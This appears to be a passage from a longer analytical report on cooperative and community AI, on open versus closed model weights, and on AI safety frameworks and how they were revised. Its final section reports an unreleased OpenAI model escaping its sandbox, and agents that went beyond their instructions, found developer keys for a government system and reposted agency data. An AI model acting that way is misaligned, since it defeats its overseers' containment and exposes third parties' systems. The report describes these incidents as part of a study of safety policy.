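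In a January 2015 grant proposal, Günter Mühlberger, who led the project at the University of Innsbruck, had to explain what would happen when the European Union grants funding the research ended. He suggested a cooperative because it would try to give its members the best service instead of the highest profit. He also liked that members could sell their shares only at face value, which prevented speculation. READ-COOP opened on July 1, 2019, the day after the funding ran out.

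Mühlberger had given practical reasons for forming a cooperative four years before he acted on them. The EU had asked applicants for new business models, and he had earlier considered a cooperative through which universities could buy text-recognition software at wholesale prices. His advisers came from the Raiffeisen cooperative banks, whose movement began with a devout Christian mayor in 19th-century Germany, not with socialism. At the opening he described READ-COOP as "a democratically organised organisation" that could also do business, according to the University of Innsbruck's *Transkribus becomes European cooperative society*.

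Still, READ-COOP was the first Austrian university spin-out to become a cooperative. Universities there normally turn research into limited companies and keep some of the shares. READ-COOP's *A cooperative to unlock our written past* describes the usual route as "an easier, more profitable path". The founders gave up the chance of a lucrative sale, but several universities had developed the technology with public money, so it is not certain that anyone could have claimed a fortune from it.

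### One member, one vote

READ-COOP's *Statutes of the READ COOP SCE with limited liability* (2022) set out a compromise between one vote per share and one vote per member. A share costs €250. An individual has one vote, however many shares they buy. An institution must buy at least four shares and gets one vote for every four, up to a maximum of five votes.

A hypothetical cooperative has 60 individuals with one share each, nine archives with four shares each, and one company with 104 shares. The company proposes doubling the prices, and all the other members oppose it.

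| Voting rule | Company | Nine archives | 60 individuals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One share, one vote | 104 | 36 | 60 | Passes, 104 to 96 |
| One member, one vote | 1 | 9 | 60 | Fails, 1 to 69 |
| READ-COOP's rule | 5 | 9 | 60 | Fails, 5 to 69 |

The company has paid €26,000 for its shares, which would be enough to control the organization if each share carried one vote. Under READ-COOP's rule, the company's last 84 shares carry no votes.

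The terms are even harder on funders who do not use the service. They must buy more than 1,000 shares, for over €250,000, to get the five votes a library can get for €5,000. Together they can never hold more than a quarter of the votes. The shares earn no interest, and members who leave have no claim on the reserves. These rules keep the users in charge and give venture capitalists almost no reason to invest.

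However, few users have joined. Terras (2025), in *Cooperative AI in the Archive*, counts 261 members and more than 400,000 registered users. Some members are universities and archives that represent many users, but most people who use Transkribus have no vote. The socialist argument from contribution implies that many of them should have one, because the system learns from their corrections. In 2019 its developers estimated that recreating the data they had collected would cost at least €2–3 million.

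Attendance at the annual meeting, including proxies, has also fallen, from 62% in 2020 to 29% in 2025, as the membership grew. That is still high for a cooperative; Terras and colleagues cite research in which 95% or more of members took no part in governance. Their survey of members received 34 replies, mostly from early joiners. Twenty-seven respondents said that dealing with READ-COOP felt different from dealing with other technology providers. When asked how institutions benefit from joining, 30 mentioned the discount.

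Thibault Clérice, a researcher who works on a competing program, reviewed the first version of the paper and refused to approve it. He asked whether members join for the cooperative or for the discount. He also pointed out that READ-COOP trains models on its users' data and sells access to the models without letting anyone download them, much as OpenAI does. Terras and colleagues replied in the revised paper that large AI companies could absorb anything READ-COOP published and drive it out of business. A cooperative can have the same commercial reasons for secrecy as a company, but its members can vote to change the policy.

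They also write that READ-COOP could not convert to an ordinary company, as OpenAI tried to do, unless every co-owner agreed. The protection may be weaker, because the statutes let a general meeting decide on a merger or a change of legal form. But members would gain little from a conversion as long as they can't sell their shares for more than they paid.

### Guardians of the Māori language

Te Hiku Media is a nonprofit radio station in the far north of New Zealand that belongs collectively to five Māori tribes, or iwi. Peter-Lucas Jones and Keoni Mahelona, who run it, want to revive the Māori language and keep control of their community's data, according to *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022). They bought their own AI computer at half price and trained speech-recognition models on it.

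Their beliefs come from Māori tradition. One is *mana Māori motuhake*, the authority of Māori over their own affairs. *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika* explains that English writers often reduce this to "sovereignty". Another is *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, in which a guardian looks after something for a community and its descendants and is not free to sell it. Socialists would recognize the suspicion of private owners, but the community here is a people with shared ancestors, not a class of workers or everyone affected by a technology.

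Te Hiku has written this idea into its licenses. Kukutai (2024) reports that the licenses cover its two apps and the software interface that one of them uses to recognize speech. According to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, people who contribute recordings keep ownership of them, and the terms forbid using the tools for discrimination or surveillance. In its *Kaitiakitanga License*, Te Hiku Media argues that open access would let Māori be "colonised digitally", because outsiders with more money could exploit the data first. Users of its transcription tool, Kaituhi, may not build Māori data sets or language models with it.

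Te Hiku, a small organization, has collected about 1,000 hours of recorded speech with the speakers' consent. According to a *Time* report cited in *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024), its system transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy and does better than attempts by large technology companies. The community's trust probably helped, since people may be more willing to give recordings to their own radio station than to a foreign company.

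But a license binds only those who accept it. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech-recognition model it released in 2022, on web audio that included more than 1,000 hours of Māori. Mahelona and his colleagues objected publicly, but Te Hiku's license gave them no power over recordings OpenAI had found elsewhere.

### A thousand researchers and a public supercomputer

BigScience, a temporary research collaboration that never became a legal entity, came much closer to the frontier of its day. In 2022 it released BLOOM, a language model slightly larger than OpenAI's GPT-3.

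BigScience began in early 2021 with talks between Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, and two managers from the public bodies behind the French supercomputer Jean Zay. Its *Short history* records that the organizers applied for five million hours of computing time that February. They emphasized openness, inclusion and responsibility in their application, according to *BigScience* (2022), the project's own case study. They wanted people outside the richest American laboratories to help build and question a large model.

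*BLOOM* (2022) reports that more than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered for BigScience, with more from the United States than from any other country. They divided into working groups, whose chairs organized the work on data, engineering, evaluation and other matters. BigScience also drafted an ethical charter so that contributors could commit to common values and base more specific rules on them. Registration gave people access to the project's discussions but no ownership share, so BigScience was participatory but not a cooperative. The state decided who could use the supercomputer.

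BLOOM wasn't a socialist project either. *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*, from the French national research center CNRS, credits Hugging Face with launching it. Hugging Face has venture investors and makes money from services built around freely available models, so it had a commercial interest in a large open model. ActuIA quotes Wolf as saying that BLOOM showed "another way of creating, studying and sharing innovations in AI is possible". He meant cooperation among companies, academics and associations, not an economy without private owners.

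BLOOM could handle 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and anyone could download it under a license that restricted some uses. The organizers had planned BigScience as a one-year workshop. Its public grant was enough to build one large model, but it had no income and no claim on further computing time, so it never trained a successor on the same scale. Companies soon released better models.

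### An institute that opposes the race

BigScience began soon after "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned about the risks of ever-larger language models. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the paper and co-led an AI ethics team at Google, lost her job in December 2020 in a dispute over it. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) as an independent, "community-rooted" alternative to research influenced by large technology companies. Google had been able to end her work on the harms of its own products. She concluded that such research needed independent funding and people from the communities that AI harms.

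DAIR studies AI and builds data sets and small tools, but does not develop large models. Its researchers have used satellite images to study how apartheid still shapes South African cities. DAIR also supports the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data labelers and content moderators research their own working conditions. The organizers took the idea from Karl Marx's 1880 questionnaire for French workers. This is the clearest socialist influence in any of these organizations, but it shaped a research method, not DAIR's governance.

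DAIR is a nonprofit funded mainly by foundation grants, and the communities it studies don't elect its leaders. This gives it the same basic structure as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, although Gebru is a fierce critic of effective altruism. In a 2024 paper, she and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the pursuit of AGI to a group of ideologies that includes effective altruism and that they argue has roots in eugenics. Both organizations oppose the race to build more powerful AI, but for very different reasons.

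### Who would pay for a frontier model?

The main objection to community ownership is that it can't raise enough money. The known start-up funding of these four organizations is tiny by industry standards.

| Organization | Early funding | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| READ-COOP | €10.6 million for research before it opened | European Union |
| Te Hiku Media | About NZ$13 million over seven years for language technology | New Zealand government |
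| BigScience | Computing time worth about €3 million | French state |
| DAIR | $3.7 million | Foundations |

All the money in the table would cover less than four hours of the payments Anthropic has promised for the year after September 2026, which come to roughly $8 million an hour.

An AI cooperative could not easily raise the missing capital from its members. To match the $6 billion that xAI raised in May 2024, it would need 24 million members to buy a $250 share each. The largest cooperative banks have millions of members, but they took generations to recruit them and could offer a proven service. An AI cooperative would ask people to risk their money on a model that might fail, with no prospect of a large return if it succeeded.

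Schneider sees this shortage as a political choice. He argues that governments have made it easy for investors to own online businesses and should make community ownership at least as easy. He also wants limits on richer competitors that don't answer to a community. Terras and colleagues more modestly propose that research funders favor cooperatives when a publicly funded project becomes a business. That could produce more organizations like READ-COOP, but it would not pay for a frontier model.

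Public computing could do more, because a government can spend billions without asking for shares. After BigScience, Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus in 2025, an open model with up to 70 billion parameters, though it was well behind the best commercial models. A group of countries could afford something much larger, like the international institution that O'Neill and colleagues propose. Officials would decide who could use the computers and for what. Voters can replace a government, but they have far less direct control over a laboratory than READ-COOP's members have over Transkribus. Decentralists would also see this as a new form of central control.

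Another answer is that most communities don't need a frontier model. Transkribus had only 36 staff in October 2024, yet it typically gets about 5% of handwritten characters wrong, which is accurate enough to make an archive searchable. A cooperative can do well in a specialized field like this, where users know what they need and large companies see little profit.

That advantage may not last. In 2025 Terras and colleagues wrote that general language models were challenging Transkribus but could not yet match its quality or volume on historical handwriting. In September 2026 the board opened the user conference with a session on how to respond as general-purpose models "push into" its field (Transkribus, 2026). In *Bringing AI back to the community*, Park (2026) interviews READ-COOP's two executive directors, who plan to connect outside language models to the platform instead of building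 their own. Users will have to opt in before an outside company receives their data. Using outside models is a sensible way to save money, but READ-COOP's members will have no vote on how those companies train their models or what they charge.

If the cooperative ran short of money, it would have to ask its members for more, because it could not easily sell itself to an investor. It has already had to economize, and a slight staff reduction in early 2024 lowered personnel costs from 85% to 70% of turnover. Terras and colleagues cite a finding that about 80% of cooperatives survive their first five years, compared with 44% of companies in general. READ-COOP has also survived its first five years, but it started with a working product, about 25,000 registered users and years of public research behind it. Te Hiku had a radio station before it had an AI program. Both started with more than most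 AI startups have, so their survival is weak evidence that a cooperative could start from nothing.

Gebru and Torres argue that no one should build frontier models. They want developers to make systems with a defined purpose, which engineers can test properly, and to stop trying to build a machine that can do everything. On this view, cooperatives are not failing if they can't afford to build frontier models. The position is consistent and suits organizations with little money, but it does not stop other companies from building these models. If people deserve a say in AI because it affects them, they most need a say in the companies with the most powerful models, and a share in a small cooperative does not give them that.

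## Did belief decide who opened their models?

READ-COOP's members share control of the organization but don't let outsiders download its models. Meta has released some of the most capable models of their day for free download, even though Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the company's votes. Who controls an AI developer is a separate question from how openly it releases its models, and founders' beliefs may explain one better than the other.

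### What openness gives and what it risks

When AI companies call a model "open source", they mostly mean open weights, as People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains. They usually keep the training data secret.

Supporters of open weights argue that if only a few companies have the best models, everyone else depends on those companies' prices and rules. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg imagines that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had such a lawyer, he argues, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Supporters also argue that open weights allow more scrutiny, because outside researchers can test a downloaded model in ways that its developer did not choose or would not allow.

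Opponents answer that some abilities are too dangerous to make freely available. A company that sells access to a model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. It loses these controls once people run the model on their own machines, where they can also retrain it to stop refusing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open model, turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release.

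The lawyer example works because one lawyer can answer another. It works less well for biological weapons, because having the recipe for a pathogen doesn't protect anyone from a pathogen someone else makes. Zuckerberg replies that such attacks have been rare, that governments can control physical materials more easily than knowledge, and that Meta's strategy should change if harmful examples emerge. But a company can't take back a model that thousands of people have copied, whereas it can still change one it runs as an online service.

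The value of keeping a dangerous model closed depends largely on how soon open models would match it. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. With that lag, a company that keeps a dangerous model closed gives browser makers and vaccine developers about four months to prepare. Supporters of openness conclude that secrecy achieves little, while opponents think four months can matter a great deal and that somebody should also restrain the developers who catch up.

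### Belief or market position?

If belief decided who opened their models, decentralists would release everything, and the signatories of Bittensor's charter did promise open-source development. Effective altruists who fear a catastrophe would keep powerful models closed and perhaps hold back research too. Socialists want to share technology without letting companies capture it, so they might attach conditions to a release, as Te Hiku Media does with its tools. It is harder to predict what any one company would do from accelerationist beliefs, because accelerationists oppose laws against open models but would let each company do whatever is profitable.

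The rival explanation is that companies open their models while they trail the leaders and close them when they catch up. Suppose that releasing a free model would cost a company 30% of its income from selling access. A leader that earns $10 billion a year from access would lose $3 billion. A follower that earns $50 million would lose only $15 million, and might make up for that with a better reputation, new recruits and free improvements from outsiders. Its free model would also take customers from the leader. If this explanation is right, a leader should open something only when free rival models have begun to hurt its business.

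### OpenAI closes, then opens a little

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it promised to share any patents with the world and to strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. Musk gave a decentralist reason for this openness. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* quotes him as saying that the best defense against misuse of AI was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

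Three weeks later he agreed to something different. On January 2, 2016, a correspondent warned him that open-sourcing AI might make the world less safe and sent a link to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. The transcription by sdan (2024) includes that message and Ilya Sutskever's reply, written within an hour. Sutskever summarized the worry as a "hard takeoff", in which an AI rapidly improves far beyond human ability. He reasoned that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a great deal of hardware build the unsafe kind.

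Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup", according to OpenAI (2024), which released the exchange after Musk sued.

In the main text of that post, OpenAI ended the quotation just before Sutskever's other reason. VentureBeat quotes the rest of the sentence, in which he calls sharing everything the right strategy for the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Less than a month after the launch, OpenAI's research director already saw full openness as temporary and partly as a way to hire people. He wrote this privately, before OpenAI had anything worth hiding, which is good evidence that fear of dangerous AI came before any commercial reason for secrecy.

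OpenAI first acted on that fear in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. It worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI had no product to protect, which favors the safety explanation, but it had spent months showing investors terms for the capped-profit company it was about to announce.

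By March 2023 OpenAI had a very successful product, and its technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, data or training method, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever, who had earlier predicted secrecy for the sake of safety, told The Verge that month that competition was for now the more important reason. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share so much and that open-sourcing AI was "just not wise". Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*, contrasted that phrase with Meta's policy. Twenty months after the report, the public still had no full account of GPT-4's technical capabilities, as Hetzner (2024) noted in *Elon Musk's lawsuit could be the least of OpenAI's problems*.

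OpenAI's next change fits the email even less well. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that came close to OpenAI's best public one. Within two weeks Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though he added that not all his colleagues agreed. That August OpenAI released two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2. Before the release, it had retrained a copy of the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that this copy stayed below its threshold for high risk. Two days after the release, it launched the stronger GPT-5 without releasing its weights.

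The tests show that OpenAI took the danger seriously. But Sutskever's reasoning implied that it should become less open as AGI got closer, and AGI was closer than in 2019. Pressure from a free competitor explains the timing of the release better than belief does.

### Secrecy and openness without a product

The influence of belief is easier to see in organizations that sell no models, because they have no sales to protect. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it would keep most of its new research private unless it had a specific reason to publish. It feared that its results could help others build powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. The policy made it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers and for donors to judge its work. Two years later MIRI reported that the research had made less progress than it had hoped, and outsiders had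 little way to learn from the failure. Since the policy caused these problems and earned MIRI nothing, belief is the best explanation for it.

Connor Leahy's career is harder to interpret. In 2019, as a student in Munich, he tried to recreate GPT-2 and planned to publish the result. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and MIRI. He did not think his model was dangerous, but he wanted to support a habit of caution that would matter for later models.

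A year later he co-founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met on the chat service Discord and wanted to build an open alternative to GPT-3. In 2021 he argued that its releases were good for safety, because large companies already had such models and researchers without much money needed them to study how the models might go wrong. EleutherAI released a model with 6 billion parameters that year and one with 20 billion in February 2022, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

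In March 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, a London AI safety startup. That summer it published a policy for handling "infohazards", knowledge that can cause harm if it spreads. Staff sort projects into public, private and secret, and only named people may know about the secret ones. EleutherAI kept releasing models without him.

Leahy feared dangerous AI throughout, so that fear alone can't explain why he was cautious, then open, then secretive. His decisions also depended on how dangerous he judged a particular model to be and whether it would give anyone an ability they lacked. His circumstances changed too, from working with volunteers at EleutherAI, who had no sales to lose, to running Conjecture, which had investors. Startups often keep secrets, but Conjecture gave a reason that an ordinary startup would not. Leahy also went on to campaign for a halt to the development of superintelligence,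 which would hardly help a company that wanted to build it first.

BigScience released BLOOM publicly in 2022 under a license that lets people use, change and share the model but forbids certain purposes, such as giving medical advice or predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who shares the model must include the same restrictions. Strict supporters of open source do not consider this license open, because under their definition a license cannot exclude any field of use.

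The license fits the collaboration's stated values, and BigScience had no product to promote, although Hugging Face did. The license is a weak safeguard because BigScience could sue someone for breaking the terms but couldn't see what people did with BLOOM on their own computers.

### Meta opens, closes and opens again

Of all the large American companies, Meta has argued hardest for openness, and its policy has changed the most.

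| Date | What Meta did | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Gave Llama, a new language model, to approved researchers; someone leaked it within days | Behind OpenAI, which had launched ChatGPT three months earlier |
| July 2023 | Released Llama 2 for commercial use | Still behind |
| July 2024 | Released Llama 3.1, its largest model yet | Close to the best closed models |
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg warned that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened | Rebuilding its AI team after the disappointing Llama 4 |
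| April 2026 | Launched Muse Spark with closed weights | Trying to catch up after spending billions |
| October 2026 | Released the weights of Muse Spark | Behind OpenAI and Anthropic |

Zuckerberg published his main case for openness in a letter released with Llama 3.1. Fortune (2025) quotes his decentralist argument that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" because it would keep power out of a few companies' hands. But he also explained in the letter that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving Llama away would not cut its revenue. He had long resented Apple's control over what Meta could offer on iPhones and did not want to depend on another company's AI. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reports that skeptics told AFP Meta had come late to AI and hoped to "blow open the field" with a free model.

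By July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg had become more cautious about opening Meta's models. In a letter that month, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to choose carefully what to open. When Meta later launched Muse Spark, Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described its closed weights as a pivot from the company's earlier strategy and reported that Meta's shares rose 6%. Closing the model was consistent with both Zuckerberg's new caution and the need to show investors a return on an expensive team.

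Four months later, Zuckerberg again argued that openness prevents a dangerous concentration of power, and promised that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". AI had not become less dangerous in the meantime. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta may have wanted to regain momentum because its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Nolan adds that openness gave Meta a political argument it could use to seek support from users and the government.

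The release was still substantial, because Meta opened Muse Spark 1.2, which in August was its most advanced model on the market. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model runs on two desktop computers, passed the company's safety thresholds and had extra safety training. The license limits commercial use.

Market position explains Meta's record better than belief does, although the simple theory that companies close their models once they catch up needs a correction. Meta closed its models while it was still behind and hoping to catch up, and it was still behind when it opened them again. The French company Mistral is a clearer example. It made its name with open models in 2023, kept its flagship closed when it announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, and returned to open flagships after larger rivals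 had pulled ahead.

Zuckerberg may well believe what he writes about power, but his belief seems to affect how he justifies a release more than whether Meta makes one. Openness also leaves control of Meta with Zuckerberg, who decided to release Llama and could decide alone not to release Muse Spark.

### Musk releases his older models

On February 29, 2024, Musk sued OpenAI, complaining among other things that it had kept GPT-4 secret. Critics pointed out that Grok, the model made by Musk's company xAI, was closed too. On March 17 xAI released the weights of Grok-1, which was well behind GPT-4. Eleven days later it announced the stronger Grok-1.5 but did not release its weights.

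Musk later said his general rule was to open each version once the next one was fully out. In August 2025 xAI released Grok 2.5, its best model of 2024, under a license that bars people from using it to train other companies' models. A model one generation old has lost most of its commercial value, but releasing it can still win goodwill and support a legal argument.

His rule gives the public more than most American competitors do, and it fits his 2015 remark about giving AI to as many people as possible. But it makes most sense for a company that wants to protect its newest product. Someone who thought widely shared AI was the best protection against misuse would want people to have the current model, since an old one would not help them much against whoever controls the new one. A person who mainly feared misuse would test whether a model was dangerous and care less about its age.

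### Anthropic and DeepSeek

Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private. In 2023 it said that it generally does not publish research that would speed up AI capabilities, though it publishes much of its safety research. Its safety framework also treats theft of the weights as a serious danger, and publishing them would defeat the purpose of protecting them. In 2025 Dario Amodei called open source a "red herring". He argued that what matters about a competitor's model is how good it is, and that people cannot read a model's weights as programmers read source code.

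Effective altruists' fear of catastrophe would lead Anthropic to keep its models closed, but so would its business, since it earns most of its money by selling access to Claude. Older models might help separate the two explanations. Claude models from 2023 are now far weaker than those anyone can download, so releasing them would add very little danger and lose Anthropic few sales. Neither fear nor lost revenue explains well why Anthropic still hasn't released them, though a wish to protect its methods might.

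DeepSeek chose the opposite policy, and its founder's reasons are just as mixed. Liang Wenfeng also co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for DeepSeek's early work, so he did not need to satisfy venture investors. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he said keeping models closed protects a company only temporarily because others will catch up, as they were doing with OpenAI. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that keeps learning. He called open source more a cultural practice than a commercial one and said engineers take pride in having others build on their work. He also wanted China to contribute original technology after years of following others.

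He gave these reasons six months before R1 made DeepSeek famous, so he was not justifying a success after the fact. They include national pride and a belief in sharing, but not preventing tyranny or saving humanity. They also suit a company trying to catch up with its competitors. Publishing brought a little-known company worldwide attention, and attention helps with hiring, as Sutskever had noted in 2016.

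### Late 2026

The best open-weight models now come from China. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. On December 3, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese startup Moonshot, which matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model was Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind closed models. Amazon took the American lead from Meta when it released Ergo on December 1. Amazon earns much of its profit by renting out computers that customers can use to run such models.

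Chinese models are also the most popular. Companies such as Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek account for most of the favorites on Hugging Face, which hosts more than three million public models, according to the site's autumn report, as covered in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). Developers have built more than 170,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Price is part of the appeal. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, beat Claude Fable 5 in one web design test and costs $4.40 per million units of output text, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5.

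The founders of these companies rarely argue about who should hold power over AI, and several have changed their policies for plainly commercial reasons. Robin Li, the founder of the search company Baidu, argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead, but after R1 appeared, Baidu announced that it would open its own models. Moonshot released its first large open model in July 2025, after its chatbot had lost ground to DeepSeek's. Open weights also help Chinese companies win customers abroad, who may not want to send their data to China but can run a downloaded model on their own servers.

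Governments and state media have given the releases a political meaning that the founders mostly leave out. People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, presents them as a national achievement that powers the world's open-source ecosystem. In Washington, Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Zuckerberg now wants American open models to lead the world but opposes restricting Chinese ones, arguing that this would leave people with worse AI and concentrate power.

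The commercial reasons for openness may not last. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes their developers as in brutal competition and always catching up, because the best closed models keep making new, more valuable tasks possible. A Chinese company that took the lead would have the same reason as OpenAI to stop publishing its models. In September 2025, Alibaba kept its largest model, Qwen3-Max, closed while releasing smaller ones. If the other companies did the same, users could keep the models they had downloaded, but they would have to wait for new open models from another company that was behind and wanted their attention.

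## Did belief decide which safety promises were kept?

A company that keeps its weights private can still restrict or withdraw a model, but it doesn't have to. Since 2023 the leading American developers have published safety frameworks meant to oblige them to do so. These promises were easy to keep while models were weak. They became harder to keep in 2025 and 2026, as models approached the danger thresholds, rivals kept building, and the US government pressed for fewer restrictions.

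### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on September 19, 2023. The policy assigned each model an AI Safety Level (ASL), a system modeled on the rules that require biology laboratories to take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the day. ASL-3 would cover any model that made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did, or that showed early signs of acting on its own. Anthropic planned to define the higher levels later.

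Each level had required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to test often enough that a model would not reach the next level unnoticed. It would test again whenever a model had used four times as much effective computing power as at the last test, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. The tests were supposed to give a warning at about a sixth of the computing power at which the danger would begin. If a model tested at 1 unit gave no warning, the danger should have begun no earlier than about 6 units, and the next test was due by 4.

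Anthropic's policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if tests gave a warning and the safeguards were not ready. The policy did not require anyone to predict when AI would become dangerous, and it gave a company that wanted to keep growing a reason to solve its safety problems first. It suited people who feared a catastrophe but had decided to build AI anyway, because it let them continue until there was evidence of danger.

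Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and it did so repeatedly.

| Date | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Longer gaps between tests; permission to lower safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones | A year's experience had shown the first version to be too rigid |
| March 2025 | More detailed thresholds for weapons and for AI that does AI research | To match safeguards more closely to abilities |
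| May 14, 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | To clarify which attackers the standard covered |
| February 24, 2026 | No more promise to pause alone; new safety roadmap, risk reports and outside reviews | Competition and weak regulation |

In May 2025, Anthropic followed the policy for the first time when doing so was expensive. It had no proof that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, but it could not rule this out, so it launched the model with ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that block dangerous answers. However, it had narrowed the security standard eight days earlier, which made the promise easier to keep.

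Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic had previously promised whatever safeguards would keep the risk acceptable, even if no other company did the same. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it was both leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Firstpost reports that the company blamed the change on "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

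Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also added duties. The company must publish regular reports on the risks of its models, and outside reviewers examine some of these reports. Outsiders can therefore learn more about a danger than before, but Anthropic has promised less about how it will respond. Anthropic issued version 3.1 in April, and its policy page records another update in May.

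### Why the same fear supports both policies

Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI director now at Anthropic, led the rewrite of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that he had pushed for the change for about a year. He points out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might if its rivals made no similar promises. He also admits that many people thought the company had bound itself "to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

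In a discussion of the same essay on the forum LessWrong, one critic replied that Anthropic's employees had never described the policy as depending on other companies, and that Anthropic could have written this condition down if it existed. The critic called the change from an unconditional promise to a conditional one "massive". Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

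Fear of catastrophe can support either version. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrates the case for the new one with invented odds. In the example, things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if someone else does. If Anthropic stops alone, the odds fall to 60%, but if everyone slows down, they might rise above 80%. Someone who accepts these numbers would ask all companies to slow down but refuse to go first.

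The argument's weak point is the 20-point difference, which outsiders can't measure. The leaders of any company can believe they are the careful ones, as OpenAI's founders did when they compared themselves with DeepMind. The argument also leaves out what an unconditional promise can achieve. Anthropic had hoped that rivals would copy its policy, and they have less reason to copy a promise that lapses if they don't copy it.

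The founders' fear of catastrophe explains why Anthropic wrote a detailed policy two months before OpenAI's board crisis and before any law required one. But their fear had not weakened by 2026, so it doesn't explain that year's change. By then, Anthropic's competitors had grown stronger, and the regulation the founders had hoped for had not arrived.

### OpenAI, Meta and xAI

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework rated models' risk from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy. OpenAI promised not to release any model still rated high after safeguards, or further develop any still rated critical.

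In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list and said it would deal with political manipulation through its rules for users. It also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but it would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. Anthropic, which had very different owners and a very different board but the same competitors, had added a similar exception six months earlier.

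OpenAI's actions in 2026 were more drastic than its promises. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that it paused the training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment used for testing. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the pause to July, after a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused again in September after its agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case they found developer keys for a Department of Education system, and in another they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere.

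OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again. It had stopped training twice in three months, even though its leaders reject the effective altruist label and its board had once lost a fight with its own staff over caution. But it stopped while lawmakers and experts were pressing AI companies to slow down, and after embarrassing incidents, whereas a safety framework is supposed to make a company act before such incidents happen.

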